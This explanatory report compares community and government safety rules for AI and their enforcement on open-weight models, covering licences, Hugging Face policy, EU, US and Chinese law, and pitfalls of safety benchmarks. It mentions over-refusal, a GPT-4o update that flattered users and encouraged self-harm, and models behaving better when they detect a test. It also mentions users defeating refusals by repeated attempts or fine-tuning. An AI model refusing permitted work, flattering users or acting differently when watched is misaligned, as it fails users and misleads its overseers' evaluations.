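# Community-set and government-set rules for AI safety behaviour, and their enforcement on open-weight models

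## Who sets safety rules for AI, and what publishing the weights changes

Safety rules for artificial intelligence concern a model's safety behaviour, which is what the model does when its output could cause harm. For example, a rule might cover whether the model helps a user attack a computer network or follows its operator's instructions. The rules come from two main sources. Members of the open-source community, including the developers who publish models and the websites that distribute them, set community rules, which lack the force of law. Governments set state rules through statutes, technical standards and export controls, and can penalise those who break them.

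Do community-set or government-set rules produce more consistent and reliable behaviour in the models people use? And since many developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, copy and alter, how does publication affect the enforcement of a rule, whoever wrote it? The two questions are hard to separate because a statute and a licence may both work on a company that runs its model on its own servers but fail against a stranger with a copy on a private machine.

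### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns its input into text through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The model's weights are the numbers it applies to the input in those operations. Training adjusts the weights, at great expense, so that they store what the model learns. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. They can also change it by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning and costs very little compared with the original training.

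The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers that it controls or authorises. Customers use the model over the internet, and the developer decides who has access. In June 2026, according to Dawn, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening every user looked too complicated, so Anthropic took both models offline for everybody, which it could do because no customer had a copy of the weights.

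Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and neither its developer nor a government can recall the copies. Developers and users still have good reasons to want such models. A hospital or a bank can run one without sending data to an outside company, a firm can adapt one to a narrow task, and no supplier can withdraw it from a business that depends on it. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights.

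People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually an overstatement. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes three components of an advanced model: the training data, the code and the weights. In science, open source has meant that outsiders can inspect all the materials and repeat the work. In software, it has also meant a licence that lets them modify and redistribute the result. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition for software, has published one for AI that keeps to those standards. Many "open" releases don't meet it because the developer withholds the training data or part of the code. Users can run and alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

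The missing data and code make little difference to enforcing safety rules, because anyone with the weights alone can change what a model does. Lambert and Brand (2026) therefore prefer "open-weight" as the precise term in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of how widely people use these models, and they count any language model whose weights are available, whatever its licence.

### Where safety behaviour sits

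Refusal training, in which a developer trains a model to decline harmful requests, is a built-in safeguard because the resulting behaviour is stored in the weights and copied with them. Service safeguards are filters, monitors or account checks that a host (a company that runs the model on its servers and sells access) places around the model, so copying the weights does not copy them.

Suppose a user asks a closed model for working code to break into a company's network. The host may have tied the user's account to a payment card or a verified identity. A classifier, typically a smaller model that sorts text into dangerous and harmless, may stop the request before the main model processes it. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse. If it complies, another classifier can block the answer. The host can also keep logs, look for patterns across many requests that each seem harmless,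 and ban the account. When somebody finds a way round these defences, the developer can fix them for all users at once. Services differ in how many of these layers they have and how well each one works, but any company that controls the servers can use all of them.

Now suppose the same user downloads an open-weight model and types the same request. There is no account to ban, and nobody else reads the logs. Unless the user installs a filter, only the model's refusal training stands in the way, and the user can try again as often as they like. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks. The model occasionally refused, mainly when a task called for reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading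 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals. The testers did not need to modify the model, though a user with the weights can often train refusals away easily.

Many people use open-weight models through a host instead of downloading them. A host can run every service safeguard that the developer of a closed model can, but a user it turns away can go to a less careful host or download the weights. A rule that requires monitoring or account checks can therefore cover all authorised use of a closed model through one company, while for an open-weight model it has to be applied to each host separately and does not cover private copies. A rule that requires the model to refuse certain requests also affects downloaded copies, but the recipient can remove the refusals.

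### Who writes the rules

The three main kinds of community rules are licences, hub policies and release norms. A licence sets the terms on which a developer lets others use its weights. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. A hub policy governs a model hub, a website where developers publish weights and others download them. Hugging Face, the largest hub, can remove uploads that break its content rules. A release norm is a less formal expectation among developers about how to publish responsibly, such as posting a description of the model's tests and known weaknesses beside the weights.

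State rules also take several forms. The European Union's AI Act is a statute that places duties on developers of general-purpose models. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since 2023, apply to both open and closed models, though Özcan and colleagues note that they deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected behaviour. A technical standard sets out detailed procedures or tests, and gains legal force when a law relies on it. Export controls restrict who abroad may obtain a technology. The June 2026 order to Anthropic had a similar aim, since it restricted access by nationality.

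Much of what currently guides developers comes from safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, which are neither community-set nor government-set rules. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. These frameworks are voluntary, like community rules, but a single firm writes each one and can change it. Outsiders may also have no way to check whether the firm follows it. Özcan and colleagues point out that when Meta released its most advanced open-weight series in 2025, it published no assessment of the models against its own framework, and the framework had not committed it to publish one.

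Governments also draft voluntary codes. One is the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025, a guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. Its drafters recognised that a developer has little ability to monitor an open-weight model after release, so they encouraged pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model. In the United States, the standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework*, and the White House has a newer voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. Open models fell outside that scheme as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

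The most useful way to sort these rules is by whether breaking them can bring a penalty. The AI Act counts as a state rule because authorities can punish a breach. The code attached to it counts as voluntary, even though officials organised the drafting and the Act gives companies a reason to sign. Company policies form a separate class, so when a firm keeps its own promises, that is evidence about company policy, not about legislation or the open-source community's rules. A rule's class can change, and Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into legal requirements.

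### Who publishes the leading open-weight models, and how far they trail

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that downloads of Chinese models overtook downloads of American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, roughly twice as many as Llama. Other prominent Chinese publishers are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the Kimi models), Z.ai (the GLM models) and Xiaomi. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia publish open-weight models in the United States, as does Mistral in France.

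Downloads are a rough guide to use, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly and a company that downloads a model once may serve it to many customers. But traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, agrees with the download data. Chinese models handled 72.7% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand could observe there in January 2026. They also found that about three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which are small by current standards. This matters for rules written with the most powerful systems in mind.

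The most capable open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Researchers measure the lag by finding the earlier closed model that matched an open model's test score and comparing the two release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. In May 2026 it estimated that the lag had averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. An October 2025 estimate was about three months. In April 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days apart and scored 151.6 and 159.4 respectively, though their margins of error overlapped.

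On cyber tasks the lag looks somewhat longer. AISI reported in July 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on 70 short hacking problems as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. These figures cover only cyber capabilities, and AISI cautions against drawing inferences about other fields.

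It would also be risky to assume that the gap will keep narrowing. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had recorded, and AISI could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then outperformed GLM-5.2 in a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. The most recent estimate, dated 16 October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts the gap at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as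 the best open-weight model. Epoch AI used its own cyber index, so its figure and AISI's cannot be combined to show a trend.

All these numbers depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap could also be overstated, because testers often reach open models through outside hosts, some of which may run them in degraded form. Four months is probably the low end for general capability. Even eight months would be a short time for a defender who relies on the service safeguards around closed models, because a model of similar ability then becomes available without them. These abilities are already considerable. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security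 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

### Who owns the main hub

Most of these models reach the public through Hugging Face, a company founded in France in 2016 and now based in New York. Its site holds more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users. Other hubs exist, such as China's ModelScope, but Lambert and Brand call Hugging Face the primary destination for open models, so its policies have a wider effect than those of any other hub.

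Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia has been a shareholder since 2023 but does not yet own the company. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected completion date. In October the US Department of Justice was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Jensen Huang, who had championed the deal as Nvidia's chief executive, then resigned. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* described the sale as still pending in mid-November.

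If Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face goes through, the people who decide which models may stay on the hub will work for a company with a stake in those decisions. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, calls Nvidia the site's largest contributor of open models and data, with more than 500 models. He promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. On safety, he writes only that Nvidia can help improve it, and he makes no commitment about which models the hub will refuse or remove. Hugging Face's rules would still not be law, but they would move somewhat from community rules towards company policy.

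## How to measure whether a rule produces consistent and reliable behaviour

A safety rule may change how a model behaves at release but have little effect on most of the AI in use, because hosts and users run the model in different forms. Measuring a rule's effect therefore requires testing copies. A copy is a set of weights as one host or user runs it, including any changes and filters they have added.

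A model's name is not enough to identify the version being tested. According to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of companies that host open-weight models, hosts offer the same model with different safety filters and different quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save memory. Test results from one host's version may therefore not apply to another's.

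### Reliability and consistency

A copy's safe-response rate is the share of dangerous requests to which it responds without giving harmful help. Reliability is the average of this rate over all copies, weighted by use, so a copy that handles 30% of requests counts for 30% of the average. If copy *i* handles a share *wᵢ* of all use and has a safe-response rate of *sᵢ*, then:

reliability = *w₁s₁* + *w₂s₂* + … + *wₙsₙ*

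Consistency is how little the rate varies between copies. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, measures this variation but can hide a dangerous copy that has few users, so it is better to report the worst copy's rate as well. For open-weight models, that rate will often be very bad because somebody can usually make a copy that refuses almost nothing. It therefore helps to report how much people use such copies.

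The usage weights in this average are hard to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, but nobody can centrally monitor how people use the copies. Anyone who estimates reliability has to guess how much use happens on private machines, and should show how the result changes under different guesses.

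The frequency of each kind of request also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. It proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. If a model refuses 95% of each of two kinds of harmful request, and one kind is a hundred times as common, the model will answer about a hundred times as many requests of that kind. This calculation leaves out severity, though, and a rare request for help with a biological weapon could matter more than thousands of requests for insults. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm.

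### How much use a rule shapes

A rule affects a given use of AI only if it applies to the model, the developer or host follows it, and the resulting safety behaviour survives later changes to the copy. Coverage is the share of AI use to which the rule applies. Adherence is the share of that covered use supplied by developers or hosts who comply. Persistence is the share of the rule-following use in which the safety behaviour survives modification and redistribution. Each is a share of the one before, so they multiply:

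share of use the rule shapes = coverage × adherence × persistence

All the numbers in this example are invented. Models respond safely to 50% of dangerous requests without a rule and 95% where a rule is followed. A government rule covers 60% of use, because some developers are outside the government's reach, but the threat of penalties raises adherence to 90%. A community rule covers 95% of use, but adherence is only 40%.

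| Rule (all numbers invented) | Coverage | Adherence | Persistence | Share of use shaped | Average safe-response rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 37.8% | 67.0% | 21.8 points |
| Community | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 26.6% | 62.0% | 19.9 points |
| State | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.3 | 16.2% | 57.3% | 16.6 points |
| Community | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 11.4% | 55.1% | 14.3 points |

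The average in the top row is 50% plus 37.8% of the 45 points the rule adds. Persistence falls when developers release weights openly and users modify them. A fall from 0.7 to 0.3 removes more than half of each rule's effect and reduces the state rule's lead from 5.0 points to 2.2.

The standard deviation also falls, because fewer copies reach 95% while the worst copies stay at 50%. This fall is not an improvement, since behaviour would be perfectly consistent at 50% if nobody followed the rule. Consistency is only useful when the average is also high.

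Plausible changes to the inputs put the community rule ahead. With persistence at 0.7, raising its adherence from 40% to 60% increases its average to 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for the state rule. Cutting the state rule's coverage from 60% to 40% lowers its average to 61.3%, just below the community rule's 62.0%. The community rule also comes out ahead if the state rule's content is weaker and raises the safe-response rate only to 80%.

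Persistence can change the order of the two rules only if it differs between them. Suppose the state rule requires hosts to run filters, and the community rule asks developers to keep dangerous technical material out of the training data. A user can avoid the filters by running the weights privately, but teaching a model a subject it never learned takes more work. If persistence is 0.3 for the filters and 0.7 for the training-data rule, the community rule leads by 62.0% to 57.3%.

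The example also assumes that the rule causes the whole rise from 50% to 95%. Some developers would have trained their models to refuse anyway, so counting those models as successes exaggerates the rule's effect. A rule could also push users towards copies outside its reach, which would lower the average.

### Comparing rules that nobody assigned at random

The clearest way to measure a rule's effect would be to randomly assign some developers to follow a state rule and others a community rule, but no one has the power to do this. Comparisons between developers in different countries are less clear, because the developers differ in money, skill and commercial aims as well as in the rules they follow. Many developers are also subject to both kinds of rule. For example, a Chinese company that publishes on Hugging Face must follow both Chinese law and the platform's rules.

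Much of what a test finds may reflect the developer's own habits rather than the rule. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that successive models within the Llama and Qwen families behaved similarly. The two families differed from each other, but not to a statistically significant degree, since each had only a few generations to compare. Still, a gap between Llama and Qwen could easily reflect how Meta and Alibaba prefer to train models, whatever rules apply to them.

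Users also choose which models they use. In *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, some members called the safety filters of closed models paternalistic and valued open-weight models because they could set their own standards. If their conversations contain more harmful answers, that may be partly because of what they ask for.

Three imperfect comparisons can substitute for the experiment. One compares how a single developer's model behaves on matters that a rule covers with how it behaves on matters that the rule doesn't cover. For example, since China's rules for generative AI focus on content, a tester could compare a Chinese model's responses to requests for prohibited content with its responses to hacking requests. The company, its budget and the weights are the same in both cases.

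However, topics differ in difficulty, and a company may have commercial reasons to care more about one than another. Testers can partly correct for this by measuring the same gap in a model from a developer the rule doesn't cover. If the gap is 30 points for the regulated developer and 10 for the unregulated one (again, invented numbers), the rule may explain the 20-point difference.

The grading can also differ by topic. Researchers usually have another language model judge whether each response is safe. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as graders on responses about violence and related harms, and on responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. Each response was translated into five other languages, which should not change the verdict. On a scale where 1 is perfect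 agreement and 0 is chance, Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts agreed across languages at 0.80 for the violence group and 0.46 for the advice group. The lower figure is partly due to the statistic, which can drop when nearly all the verdicts are the same. But the graders also disagreed with one another. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the advice unsafe, on the ground that a language model should not give it. A measured difference between regulated and unregulated topics could therefore come from the grader.

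A tester can also run the same test on one open-weight model through a host and on a private machine. The weights are the same, so any difference comes from the host's filters and other serving choices. To separate those causes, the tester should match the private machine's quantization and settings to the host's, or at least test several hosts.

The tester also has to record whether the system or the model itself stopped a harmful answer. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, separates requests that the system blocks (service safeguards) from those that the model declines (built-in safeguards). *UniSAFE* counts blocks as non-harmful outcomes, whereas *Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark of harmful jokes, counts blocked or empty replies as harmful to avoid dropping difficult items. Blocks made up well under 1% of the samples in *Harm or Humor*, but the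 result of a comparison between hosted and downloaded models could depend on them.

The remaining option is to compare the same developers' practice before and after a rule takes effect. Over the same months, however, models become more capable, test questions leak, and other rules arrive. Companies may also change their practice early because they expect the law, or may already be doing voluntarily what it later requires. In both cases the comparison would show little change on the date itself, even though the law may have prompted the early changes or may now stop companies from dropping the voluntary practice. Developers not covered by the law provide a useful check, because a trend that also appears among them probably has some other cause.

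Open-weight models are easier to retest, since a tester can keep old weights and run them on a new test years later, while closed models may become unavailable. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anyone studying that version now has to rely on results people saved at the time.

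### How safety tests can mislead

All these comparisons depend on the safe-response rate, and the tests behind it have known faults. One is that they count every refusal as a success, so a model that refused everything would score 100% on a list of dangerous requests despite being useless. Models often refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Airavata, an Indian model in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests in one test and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones.

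Researchers disagree on how closely safety and over-refusal are related. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh test questions, found a strong correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between over-refusal and harmful answers. The conflict may partly come from what they counted, since *SSP-Bench* describes models that refuse more harmful requests, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas counted harmful content, which a model can avoid without refusing, by giving a safe answer. In either case, a rule's effect on over-refusal should be reported alongside its effect on safety, because a rule that merely makes models refuse more of everything has a drawback that the safe-response rate does not show.

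A single safety score can also combine largely unrelated behaviours. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines HELM Safety, a public ranking based on five sets of tests. Four of the sets concern harmful requests, and average pass rates on three of those were between 92% and 94%, which leaves little room for a rule to show improvement.

The fourth set, HarmBench, still distinguished between the models, so Stewart and colleagues tested whether it measures a single tendency to refuse. They took the results of 81 models on 398 questions, hid a fifth of them, and tried to predict the hidden results from the rest. Using a single inferred score for each model, plus the characteristics of each question, gave a prediction error of 0.322. Separate scores for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text cut the error to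 0.258, so a single tendency did not explain all the results. The copyright score differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends largely on whether the model memorised it. A rule against reproducing books could therefore raise a model's HarmBench score without making it any less likely to help with an attack.

The choice of benchmark may determine whether a rule appears to work. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of refusal often ranked the models differently, with some correlations near or below zero. They caution that this need not mean the tests are bad, since "refusal" may cover several distinct behaviours. It is sensible to choose tests of the particular behaviour a rule requires, and to do so before seeing the results.

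Grading errors affect every topic to some degree. Simple programs that search for phrases such as "I cannot" do badly. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested one that labelled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. An AI grader in the same study agreed well with human readers, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that AI graders performed close to chance on responses to deliberate attacks. The human-checked sample in that study contained only responses that another grader had already flagged as harmful, so the error rate does not apply to ordinary tests. AI graders are usable if people check a sample of their verdicts for each kind of copy and topic in the comparison.

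Developers who have a benchmark's questions can also train a model to pass them without making it safer elsewhere, and Yu and colleagues found that 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed data. The same can happen by accident when published questions end up in training data. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) lists such leakage, along with scores that have reached the ceiling, among the reasons many public benchmarks are no longer valid. When *SSP-Bench* replaced fixed questions with new ones, models moved an average of 2.65 places in the ranking, and one moved seven. Some of that movement may reflect only the change of questions, but a developer that knows which public test a regulator or model hub will use has a reason to prepare for it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that does so may behave better when tested, even on new questions.

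Chance alone can produce differences as large as those in the invented example. For averages of 67% and 62%, a tester would need about 700 independent requests per rule to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 5 points, and more if many requests came from the same few copies. Researchers often skip this calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

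## Writing the rule: licences, hub policies, laws and technical standards

Few rules set requirements for how a model itself must behave, so safety tests can check compliance with only a few of them. Licences mostly restrict what users may do with a model, and hub policies restrict what people may upload. The main European and American laws on advanced models require developers to write plans, publish documents and report incidents. Of the major texts, only a Chinese national standard specifies how often a model must answer acceptably or refuse.

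### Licences that restrict use

The best-known template for a responsible-use licence comes from BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the language model BLOOM. Its OpenRAIL-M licence lets anyone copy, modify and sell a model without paying a fee, but an attachment bars 13 kinds of use, including exploiting children, giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on, including by offering it over the internet, must bind the next user to the same restrictions. This duty also covers new models trained on the first model's output to perform similarly.

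None of the 13 items mentions hacking, so someone who used such a model to break into a network would breach only the general ban on illegal use. BigCode, a related project for models that write code, adapted the licence and added a ban on generating malware or other content meant to harm electronic systems. It also narrowed the ban on medical advice to cover only advice meant to replace a professional's.

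Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids users to create malicious code or do anything that could impair a website or computer system. It also forbids them to remove safety measures. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and the two OpenRAIL licences have no such clause, although removing a model's refusal training is the obvious first step for someone who wants its help with an attack.

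All these terms bind the people who use or distribute the model, but none requires the developer to train it to refuse anything. A developer who released a model under the BigCode licence would not breach it even if the model wrote ransomware on request. A licence may therefore change what people do with a model without changing its safe-response rate.

It is also unclear who could act on a breach. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, imagines that BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone online. Mitchell could not tell from the licence whether the victim or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether the company had to. BigCode's version is written as both a copyright and patent licence and a contract with the licensor, which strengthens the licensor's claim but does not obviously help the victim. Both OpenRAIL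 licences reserve a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this has little practical effect when the weights are on a private machine.

The licensor can also make exceptions. BigScience advises users who think their restricted use is harmless to contact the licensor, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites similar requests. Meta's policy bans military use, but TechRadar reported that the company had offered Llama to American agencies and contractors, including Lockheed Martin, for national security work. In this respect Meta's terms work like company policy, although they are written like a community licence.

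### Why an open-source licence cannot ban harmful uses

The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition sets ten criteria for a software licence. The sixth forbids restrictions on the field in which someone uses the program, such as business or genetic research. The Initiative's newer definition for AI likewise requires that anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission. A licence that bans using a model to write malware or make biological weapons therefore meets neither definition. The people behind the OpenRAIL licences accept that these licences are not open source.

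The MIT and Apache licences do qualify, and neither contains a safety clause. The MIT text, which Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) reproduces, lets anyone use the software "without restriction" as long as copies keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 adds terms on patents and on marking changes.

There are practical reasons to keep use restrictions out of licences. A program may combine hundreds of components by different authors, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, a company would struggle to work out how it could use the program. Authors also disagree about what is harmful. A hospital that used a BigScience-licensed model to interpret test results would breach the licence, however well the model performed. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone who already intends to commit a crime such as extortion.

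BigScience argues that use restrictions give the licensor something to enforce when misuse occurs. This argument is much more persuasive for companies that host a model or build products on it than for anonymous users, because a licensor can identify the companies and threaten to sue. The dispute is therefore partly about who causes the harm. If most serious misuse passes through identifiable businesses, a use restriction could prevent some of it without burdening everyone else too much. If most of it happens on private machines, the restriction mainly burdens people who read and follow licences.

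### Fewer downloads now come with a safety clause

The share of Hugging Face model downloads under licences that ban harmful uses has fallen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that licences with an acceptable use policy accounted for 14.5% of downloads in 2023 and 9.7% in 2025. Over the same period, the share under open-use licences, which allow any use, rose slightly from 54.1% to 55.1%, and the share for models with no documented licence rose from 29.5% to 31.2%.

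A caption in the same study instead describes acceptable-use licences as replacing open-use ones. The two accounts may cover different periods. Up to 2022, models without a documented licence had 17.3% of downloads and those that required only attribution had 0.2%. The other types had up to 82.5%, probably mostly open use because responsible-use licences were new. If so, acceptable-use licences' share of downloads rose until about 2023 and then lost part of that gain.

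Licences that ban harmful uses covered only about a tenth of downloads in 2025. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some models with no documented licence are modified copies of restricted ones. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced which models were derived from which among 1.86 million models. They found that licences tended to become more permissive as developers fine-tuned existing models, for example changing from a Llama 3 licence to Apache 2.0, and that some of these changes departed from the original model's terms. Relabelling a copy doesn't cancel Meta's conditions, but the next user may never see them. Laufer and colleagues also found that permissive licences, mainly Apache and MIT, made up more than 60% of reported licences when counted by model instead of by download.

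Prominent releases since then fit the decline. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, called this a true open-source licence without commercial restrictions but objected that Meta released only the weights. DeepSeek had moved the same way earlier, publishing its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that listed forbidden uses and its R1 model a month later under the MIT licence.

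Some developers are adding restrictions to protect their business rather than for safety. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, explains that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires a product to display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. BestHub, a technology site, reports that MiniMax's licence for its M2.7 model bans commercial use without written permission. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, says open-weight licences in general are increasingly customised, with terms on branding, user numbers and training competing models as well as acceptable use. The number of "restrictive" licences could therefore rise while the number with safety clauses falls.

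### What hub policies cover

A hub policy applies to everything on the site, whatever licence the uploader chose. Hugging Face's content policy bans content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors platforms' terms. The second ban could cover a model trained specifically to write malware, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model that will write malware only if a user asks in the right way. Read literally, it might require removing a large share of the capable models on the site.

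According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every uploaded file for malware and warns users about infected ones. This protects people who download files, but a model whose files contain no malware can still write attack code. To catch that, somebody has to test the model or read its description and judge what it is for.

GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, has dealt with a similar problem for longer. When attackers are using the site to deliver an active exploit or malware, GitHub restricts the material, usually by requiring a login to see it. It keeps the restrictions temporary where possible and does not aim to remove dual-use material permanently, since defenders study the same exploits. A model hub cannot make such fine distinctions, because the same weights store both the ability to find a security flaw and the ability to exploit it.

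### European and American laws

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, they must use a licence that allows free access, use, modification and distribution, and they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

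Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, and *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that regulators cannot verify their claims. The paper reports, without giving a source, that 97% of Chinese open models have permissive licences but only 12% disclose basic training data, and it calls this a clear gap with the legal definition. The gap is smaller than the paper suggests, because the exemption does not depend on releasing the training data. Summarising the training content is a separate duty that also applies to exempt developers.

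The exemption does not apply to a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Unless the developer successfully contests this presumption, it must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft. The voluntary code of practice lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must analyse. Developers can use the code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard exists.

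A rough calculation shows which models cross the line. Training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token, or word fragment, of training text. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time, and Moonshot's technical report gives 15.5 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a third of the EU threshold, even though Kimi K2 was among the most capable open-weight models of 2025. A model with 10 billion weights would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, more than ten times as much text as Kimi K2 was trained on. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the systemic-risk duties probably cover at most a quarter of open-model downloads. They could cover a larger share of dangerous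 use, because the most capable models are the most likely to reach the threshold.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it must publish a report when they release a model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law makes no exception for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so uploading weights to a hub counts as deployment.

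New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The law will require developers to publish a framework and report incidents.

### China's measures and their numerical standard

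China's *Interim Measures* regulate services that use generative AI to produce content for the public in mainland China. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. If a user exploits the service for illegal activity, the provider must respond with steps such as warnings, restrictions or suspension. The *Interim Measures* do not apply to research or to tools that are not offered to the Chinese public, so they do not cover private use of downloaded weights.

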